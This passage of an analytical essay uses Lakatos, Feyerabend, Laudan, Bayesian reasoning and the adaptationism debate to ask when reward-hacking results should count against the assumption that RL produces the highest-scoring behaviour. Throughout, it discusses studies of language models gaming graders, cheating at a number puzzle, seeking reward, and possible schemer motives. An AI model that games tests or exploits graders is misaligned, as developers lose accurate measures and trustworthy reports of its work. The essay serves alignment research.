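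The same commenter thought the toy model should account for how hard each skill is to learn. If reasoning about reward helps only a model that already has the local skill, improving that skill further may be easier than teaching the model to reason about reward. *Physics of RL* says that several of its assumptions are unrealistic, including the assumption that better local skill at a task doesn't help a model that reasons about reward.

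Researchers need measurements to judge how much each of these effects matters, but the debate about why traits spread has so far relied mostly on qualitative arguments. Apollo Research's framework for measuring training pressures, which van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues call Trait Selection Decomposition, is meant to supply those measurements.

### Whether the rivals can explain anything

These models use more information than the forecasting rule, but they also have more quantities that someone could adjust after a surprise. For example, the growth equation can fit any final probabilities $q_i$ after a run of length $T$ if we assume that the starting probabilities were proportional to $q_i e^{-R_i T}$. We can test that assumption only if someone measures the starting probabilities before training. This is easy for common behaviours, but researchers would need about three million samples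 to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million exploit even once.

Motives are harder to measure than behaviours. In a footnote, Mallen and Shlegeris admit that their definition of a motivation can describe any AI as a collection of desires to do exactly what it does in each situation. They consider this breadth useful because it lets them describe habits and goals in the same terms. But a list of motives drawn up after seeing the behaviour explains nothing, just like a reward invented to fit whatever the boat did.

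Their priors also favour different outcomes. Simplicity favours fitness-seekers and schemers, since one goal covers every situation. The number of possible long-term goals favours schemers. Speed favours fitness-seekers over schemers, because fitness-seekers can skip some reasoning, and it may favour kludges over both. Mallen and Shlegeris don't assign weights to these priors, so their model could accommodate any of the three outcomes.

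Predictions about inoculation prompting have a similar problem. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, uses the framework from *Physics of RL* to explain that asking a model to game the tests is meant to make training strengthen obedience rather than reward-seeking. But the request might instead strengthen reward-seeking and tie it to the environments where developers use the prompt. Puria thinks researchers can't yet predict which will happen.

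Each rival would nevertheless rule something out if researchers made the right measurements before training:

| Model | What to measure first | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Growth equation | The starting rates and rewards of two behaviours | Their log-odds change at a rate that doesn't match the reward gap |
| Penalised optimum | The same, plus the penalty weight | Training settles, but the odds have changed by a factor far from $e^{(R_i-R_j)/\beta}$ |
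| Behavioural selection | How often the starting model acts on each motive, and how well each scores | Motives that start rarer and score lower regularly take over |
| Toy scaling laws | How effective reward-seeking is, and how well it carries over | It has both advantages, but adding environments doesn't help it |
| Simplified calculation about variety | How well each strategy carries over | With total training fixed, more varied training doesn't favour the strategies that carry over best |

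*Physics of RL* proposes building small language models for such tests. Researchers would choose tasks where reasoning about reward helps by a known amount, and use supervised training to give models different initial tendencies to reason that way. They would then train the models on single environments and on larger sets of environments. If the toy model is right, weaker initial tendencies should be enough when the set is larger.

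Mallen and Shlegeris also say when their model should fail. If each update depends heavily on the patterns already present, an early accident can determine the result. For example, if a grader catches an AI using an exploit a few times, the AI may stop trying it and never find a subtler version that would have earned reward. They concede that the behavioural selection model wouldn't be much help in that case. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up from May 2026, adds that the model omits how an AI's motives might change when it reflects on them, but still considers the model quite predictive, especially in the short to medium term.

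A negative result shows why the order of measurement matters. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat Højmark and colleagues' experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. It did not reproduce the increase in reward-seeking. Someone who favours the rivals to reward-maximisation could reply that Olmo's training wasn't varied enough, or that its starting tendency to think about graders was too weak. Both replies may be true, and researchers can use the published checkpoints to check the starting tendency. If it is no weaker in Olmo than in a model where reward-seeking did grow, only the reply about variety is left, and researchers could test that by retraining Olmo on a wider range of tasks.

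## When to give up a core assumption

A defender of the rival models can explain away a negative result like the one on Olmo, just as a defender of the forecasting rule can explain away an exploit that a model never used. Independent checks can show whether each explanation is right, but not how many such explanations a core assumption can need before people should drop it. Philosophers of science have proposed several standards for this, and they disagree about whether people should drop a core assumption before they have a replacement.

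### Waiting for a better theory

Lakatos gave his fullest answer in an essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970). He thought researchers have an objective reason to reject a core assumption, even one with a poor record, only when a rival explains that assumption's past successes and also predicts new facts.

One of Lakatos's examples is Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, which led to rapid progress after 1913. Its supporters later began to patch it. When its formula for the light that molecules emit turned out to be wrong, they replaced $m^2$ with $m(m+1)$, which fitted the measurements but explained nothing. Wave mechanics, which appeared in 1924, explained the rules that Bohr had assumed and led physicists to discover that a crystal scatters electrons as if they were waves. Lakatos thought it was a coincidence that this rival theory arrived just as Bohr's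 supporters were running out of ideas.

The historian Thomas Kuhn had said something similar about how scientists actually behave. In his account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Rationality* summarises, scientists normally use the dominant theory to solve problems and don't seriously test it. A few anomalies cause little worry, but an accumulation can cause a crisis. Even then, Kuhn thought, scientists reject the old theory only when they accept another. Critics have disputed the historical accuracy of this account, citing Kuhn's own main example, the Copernican revolution.

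If people *ought* to give up a theory only when they have a rival to replace it, then, oddly, they ought to keep a theory that looks thoroughly false rather than admit that they don't know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Lakatos may not always have believed this, because he seemed content for people to give up Marxism without another theory of where capitalism was heading.

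Admitting ignorance is a realistic option in training, because a developer who stops trusting forecasts from reward can still measure what the model does. The developer can also always use a crude rival forecast, that training won't make a model take up an exploit it doesn't already use. Of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues put straight into reinforcement learning on their number puzzle, six never learned to cheat, so the crude forecast was right about six models and the reward-based rule about two. If a rule does worse than the crude forecast on some kind of case, people should stop using the rule for such cases, whether or not anyone has a better theory.

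### How long to wait

Paul Feyerabend objected in the same 1970 volume that a programme in decline may be about to recover. He argued that Lakatos's standard therefore forbids nothing unless it sets a time limit, and that any limit would be arbitrary: "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" With a limit, the standard would also reject theories too early, which is the fault Lakatos found in naive falsificationism.

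Lakatos's own examples support Feyerabend here. In 1815 the physician William Prout claimed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Many measurements disagreed, and defenders of the idea blamed impure samples. The chemist Jean Stas lost patience and in 1860 declared the theory without foundation. About a century after Prout, physicists found that samples chemists had considered pure were often mixtures of atoms with different weights, which no chemical reaction could separate. The defenders had been right to blame the samples, though not for the reasons they imagined, and a limit of forty years would have ended the programme too soon.

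The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more embarrassing case, in which Peter Urbach, working closely with Lakatos, classed environmental explanations of group differences in IQ as a degenerating programme in 1974. In 1987 James Flynn reported very large rises in scores between generations of the same populations. Heredity could not explain these rises, and the environmental programme became more successful than the hereditarian one.

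Lakatos replied that Feyerabend and Kuhn had confused appraising a programme with advising people what to do. It can be rational to stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, because it can be rational to take risks. But it is irrational "to deceive oneself about the risk", so supporters must admit the programme's poor record, and someone must keep a public score for both sides.

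This answers part of the objection, because a standard can be informative without ordering anyone to stop. But Lakatos also said that journals should refuse papers from people who persist with a degenerating programme, and that foundations should refuse to fund them. This advice would have affected Prout's defenders in 1860 much as a time limit would. He conceded that such decisions require common sense and may be controversial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still describes Feyerabend's dilemma as an open problem.

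### Accepting and pursuing

The philosopher Larry Laudan separated two decisions that Lakatos tended to treat as one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Laudan held that we should *accept* the research tradition that has solved the most problems, but *pursue* the one that is now solving problems fastest. Someone can therefore work on a new idea while still believing an older one that has become less productive.

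Both decisions require counting problems, and it isn't clear what counts as one problem. The motions of the planets might be one problem or eight. Krakovna and colleagues list about 60 cases of gaming, which might be 60 solved problems for people who predict from reward, or one problem solved 60 times. Laudan also gave no extra credit for predicting a result in advance. By his count, circling in the lagoon is a solved problem even though the boat's designers expected it to race. Lakatos would have wanted to know whether anyone could have worked out the circling before seeing it.

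Rates of progress are especially hard to judge for young fields. Von Eckardt (1990), in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, criticised the rule about pursuit with cognitive science in mind, when people disagreed about whether that field was worth pursuing. Most of the rivals to the forecasting rule date from 2025 or 2026, so they have hardly any record to measure. Lakatos thought that a new programme should be sheltered for a while from a powerful established rival, which is a reason to work on these models but not yet to believe them.

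### Belief by degrees

A Bayesian lowers the probability of the core assumption with each failed prediction, and never has to pick a point at which to abandon it. How to act is a separate question, which also depends on the consequences of each option. Suppose that closing a loophole in a grader takes an engineer one day, and that a run spoiled by the loophole would waste a hundred days. The engineer should close it if the probability that the model will exploit it is above 1%. So a developer can reasonably keep asking which behaviour would score highest, and keep fixing the loopholes this reveals, while believing that most of the resulting forecasts are wrong.

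The same approach gives a partial answer to Feyerabend. It sets no date for giving up a core assumption, but it shows how much each further year without a successful new prediction should lower our confidence. Suppose that a programme with a sound core has a 0.2 probability of making such a prediction in any given year, that a programme with a false core has a 0.02 probability of doing so by luck, and that we start undecided between the two. Each year without a success then multiplies the odds on the core by 0.8/0.98. Our confidence in it falls from 50% to 27% after five such years, to 12% after ten and to 2% after twenty.

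A defender of a core assumption can make failures count less against it by predicting fewer successes. If a sound programme would succeed in only 3% of years, twenty years without a success lower belief in the assumption only to 45%. But the defender then concedes that the assumption hardly helps anyone to predict anything. The calculation therefore works best if people say beforehand how often they expect to succeed.

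A probabilistic approach also requires a probability for the same record on the assumption that the core is false. That probability depends on which alternatives there are, including those nobody has thought of, so something like Kuhn's demand for a rival still applies in a weaker form. Lakatos dismissed this approach, writing that probabilism, as a theory of knowledge, "has been degenerating for a long time". He complained that probabilists had never produced the kind of historical work that Dorling did several years later, when he used probabilities to divide the blame for failed predictions.

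### Keeping an assumption that is false

Someone can also keep a core assumption while admitting that it isn't strictly true. Newton's first model of a planet and a fixed sun, for example, treated both as points. As Lakatos pointed out, Newton must have known this was wrong, since a point with mass would be infinitely dense. Lakatos used "model" to mean a set of conditions that researchers know they will have to replace, and know roughly how to replace.

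An *idealisation* of this kind is honest if its users say where it should hold, in terms of quantities that they can measure without looking at the result. The growth equation offers such a range for the forecasting rule. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the rewards of the best behaviour and its main rival, $p_1(0)$ and $p_2(0)$ their starting probabilities, and $T$ the amount of training. The best behaviour will be at least 19 times as common as its rival when

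$$(R_1 - R_2)\,T \;\ge\; \ln\frac{p_2(0)}{p_1(0)} + \ln 19.$$

An exploit that begins at one in a million and earns 0.2 more reward than honest work gets there after about 84 units of training. To use this figure, researchers would have to find out how much training one unit represents, perhaps by tracking a harmless habit in a similar run. The prediction is falsifiable, but the range is only as reliable as the growth equation, and the plain policy gradient implies a far longer wait.

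Restricting an assumption becomes a retreat when its defenders choose the limits to exclude the known failures. Lakatos studied this in a dialogue about a formula for solids with flat faces. The formula is $V - E + F = 2$, where $V$, $E$ and $F$ are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. It holds for a cube, where 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but fails for a picture frame with four mitred sides, where 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. One response is to restrict the formula to solids without holes.

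The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that adding more restrictions could eventually leave only the statement that the formula holds for all solids for which it holds. The restrictions can also exclude solids that obey the formula. For example, a rule against holes would exclude a cube with a square hole drilled straight through it, which obeys the formula because it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 10 faces. A better response is to look for a more general relationship that covers solids with and without holes.

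Limiting the forecasting rule to cases where the model finds the exploit and keeps using it makes the rule uninformative. Limiting it to agents that start with random actions is better, because anyone can check that condition before training. But this excludes too much, since language models sometimes also settle on the highest-scoring exploit. Predicting from both the reward and the starting probabilities comes closer to the more general relationship.

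Other writers have applied Lakatos's ideas to AI. In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the attempt to build intelligence out of symbols and rules a degenerating research programme. A 2026 forum post similarly argues that people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon have reacted to each disappointment by weakening the definition of AGI, until existing systems satisfied it. The post's evidence is mixed, because one of the reactions it describes was to build a harder test, ARC-AGI-2.

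The post has a different subject from this analysis. Changing a definition differs from making a false prediction about a particular training run, and nobody can rerun a debate with one assumption altered. The author also proposes their own core assumption, that current kinds of AI can only recombine what they have learned, and counted scores of about 1% on ARC-AGI-2 as support for it. Later systems have scored far above that. The author can reply that high scores alone were never supposed to refute the assumption. This reply isn't ad hoc, because they had written beforehand that a system would also have to revise its beliefs from new observations and produce more varied work as tasks became less familiar. But they still lose the support they had claimed from the low scores.

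### Optimality in biology

Biologists have argued for decades about an assumption much like the one behind the forecasting rule. An *optimality model* predicts that an animal will have whichever of the available traits would leave it with the most descendants. When the prediction fails, biologists have to decide whether to blame the model's details or the assumption that natural selection produces the best option.

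Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked this practice in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). They argued that when one story about a trait's usefulness fails, biologists usually replace it with another instead of considering a different kind of explanation. One of their examples was the tiny front legs of *Tyrannosaurus*. The animal may well have used them for something, but that wouldn't explain why they shrank. Gould and Lewontin thought they probably shrank as a by-product of growth in the head and hind legs. Training can have by-products too. When Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner trained GPT-4o-mini on honest programs, it also learned to reason about passing tests, and its gaming increased.

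Geoff Parker and John Maynard Smith replied in *Optimality theory in evolutionary biology* (1990) that such models take optimality for granted and test our understanding of the constraints and trade-offs an animal faces, not whether selection produces optimal traits. For example, Parker modelled how long male dung flies should mate. A male that mates for longer fertilises more of the female's eggs, with diminishing returns, but has less time to look for another female. The model predicted matings of about 41 minutes, and real ones lasted about 36. On this view, the five-minute gap is a reason to look for something the model leaves out. One candidate was body size. Larger males transfer sperm faster, so they should stop sooner, and later work found that they do.

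William Mitchell and Thomas Valone made the defence explicitly Lakatosian in *The Optimization Research Program* (1990). If optimality is the hard core of a research programme, biologists don't have to test it directly, and they can legitimately revise the constraints when a model fails. This answers the charge that the practice is unscientific in principle, but it doesn't show that any particular revision is good. Adding body size was a good revision because it implied something new about large males. Gould and Lewontin's complaint still applies when a second story merely fits the same facts as the first.

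Peter Godfrey-Smith found that the two sides of the debate over adaptationism were often defending and attacking different claims. In *Three Kinds of Adaptationism* (2001), he distinguished three claims, each of which can be true without the others. The empirical claim is that selection is so powerful that we can predict most traits from it alone. The methodological claim is that looking for good design is the best way to study organisms. The explanatory claim is that apparent design is the central problem of biology and selection is its solution.

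Claims about reward can be usefully divided in the same way. The core assumption behind the forecasting rule is the empirical claim, and unused exploits count against it. Turner's advice to ask which policies would score highest, and then check whether training could plausibly produce them, is the methodological claim. It could remain good advice even if most of those policies never appear. The explanatory claim would be that reward explains why trained systems become good at their tasks at all, which is the most striking fact about them. That is plausible for a game-playing agent that starts from random moves, but less so for a language model that gets much of its ability from pretraining.

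### Where reward differs from fitness

The biologists' defence is harder to use for reward, partly because the reward is written down. A biologist who finds that a bird doesn't collect food as fast as possible can propose that it is trading food against safety, because nobody has a record of what selection favoured. Someone predicting from the specified reward can't change that reward after seeing the result. They can point out that the code computed something unintended, as in Google's run with the misplaced penalty, but other people can check this by recomputing the scores.

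The other difference is that researchers can repeat the training. Biologists can rerun evolution only with organisms that breed very fast, such as bacteria. Khalifa and colleagues could remove the cheating examples from their model's training and start again. An untested excuse is therefore more suspicious here than in the case of dung flies. Being able to repeat the training also suggests a better answer to Feyerabend than a number of years, since a defender can agree to give up the assumption after a stated number of reruns. This helps less with the largest models, which are expensive to train and which outsiders can't retrain at all.

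Natural selection has usually acted on an animal's trait for many generations, while a training run may stop long before the highest-scoring behaviour takes over. A failed prediction about an animal may therefore be stronger evidence against optimality models than a failed prediction about a short training run is against reward-maximisation models.

The parallel with biology is closer for the claim about motives. No code records a system's motives, so a defender can propose a new one after each surprise, much as Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists replaced one adaptive story with another.

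### When gaming should count against the core

These standards suggest five conditions that a case should meet before it counts against the assumption that training produces the highest-scoring behaviour when it can:

1. The observed behaviour earned clearly less than some known alternative, by the reward that the code really computed. If the two tie, the assumption favours neither.
2. Someone stated the forecast, and the range in which it should hold, before seeing the result.
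3. The policy produced the alternative during training at least as often as the forecaster had said would be enough, and training continued for as long as the forecaster had asked.
4. The result recurs when researchers repeat the run.
5. A rival made the result more probable. The crude forecast that a model won't take up new exploits is an acceptable rival if nothing better is available.

The first condition excludes most of the famous examples, because the system typically scored higher by gaming than it would have by doing what its designers wanted. Gaming counts against the core assumption only when it scores lower than something else the system could have done. Evidence against the assumption more often comes from a system not using an exploit that would have raised its score.

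The table applies the two most demanding conditions, about scores and about exploration, to cases from earlier sections:

| Case | Did a known alternative score higher? | Did the policy try it often enough? | Bearing on the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boat that circled | No, circling beat finishing the race | Does not arise | Mild support |
| CoinRun agents that ran to the wall | No, seeking the coin earned the same in training | Does not arise | None |
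| GPT-4o-mini trained on honest answers | Yes, honesty | Yes | Counts against it if it covers all training, but not if it covers only reinforcement learning |
| Six models that never cheated at the number puzzle | Yes, cheating | Probably not | Little |
| Llama-3.1-8B after it had seen examples of cheating | Yes, cheating | Unknown | Possibly strong evidence against it |
| The policy with two switches | Yes, turning both on earned twice as much | Yes, in 4% of its first attempts | Counts against it, in a toy example |

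The core assumption includes the words "when it can", so the six models don't refute it if they never came across the exploit. The forecasting rule is based only on the grader and the task, so it was wrong about these models. It did much better once the models had seen examples of cheating. This supports a narrower rule, which is to predict the highest-scoring behaviour among those the model already produces at some measurable rate.

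The two switches are a problem even for the narrower rule, because training made the better behaviour rarer although the policy had tried it. Reading "when it can" as "when the updates lead there" would avoid the problem, since every small update led the other way, but it would reduce the core assumption to the claim that training goes where the updates take it. The assumption has content only if what training can reach is defined by something other than the result, such as how often the policy tried the behaviour, and it is then false for the switches. It could survive as an idealisation for policies that can adjust each complete behaviour separately, since such a policy would have learned to turn both switches on.

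Nobody has shown that a large network has failed in the same way. Llama-3.1-8B is the best candidate in the table. Researchers could settle this by searching its training records for attempts to cheat. If it made thousands of successful attempts and training still didn't make them more common, that would be strong evidence against the core assumption. If it made almost none, it had too few examples to learn to cheat.
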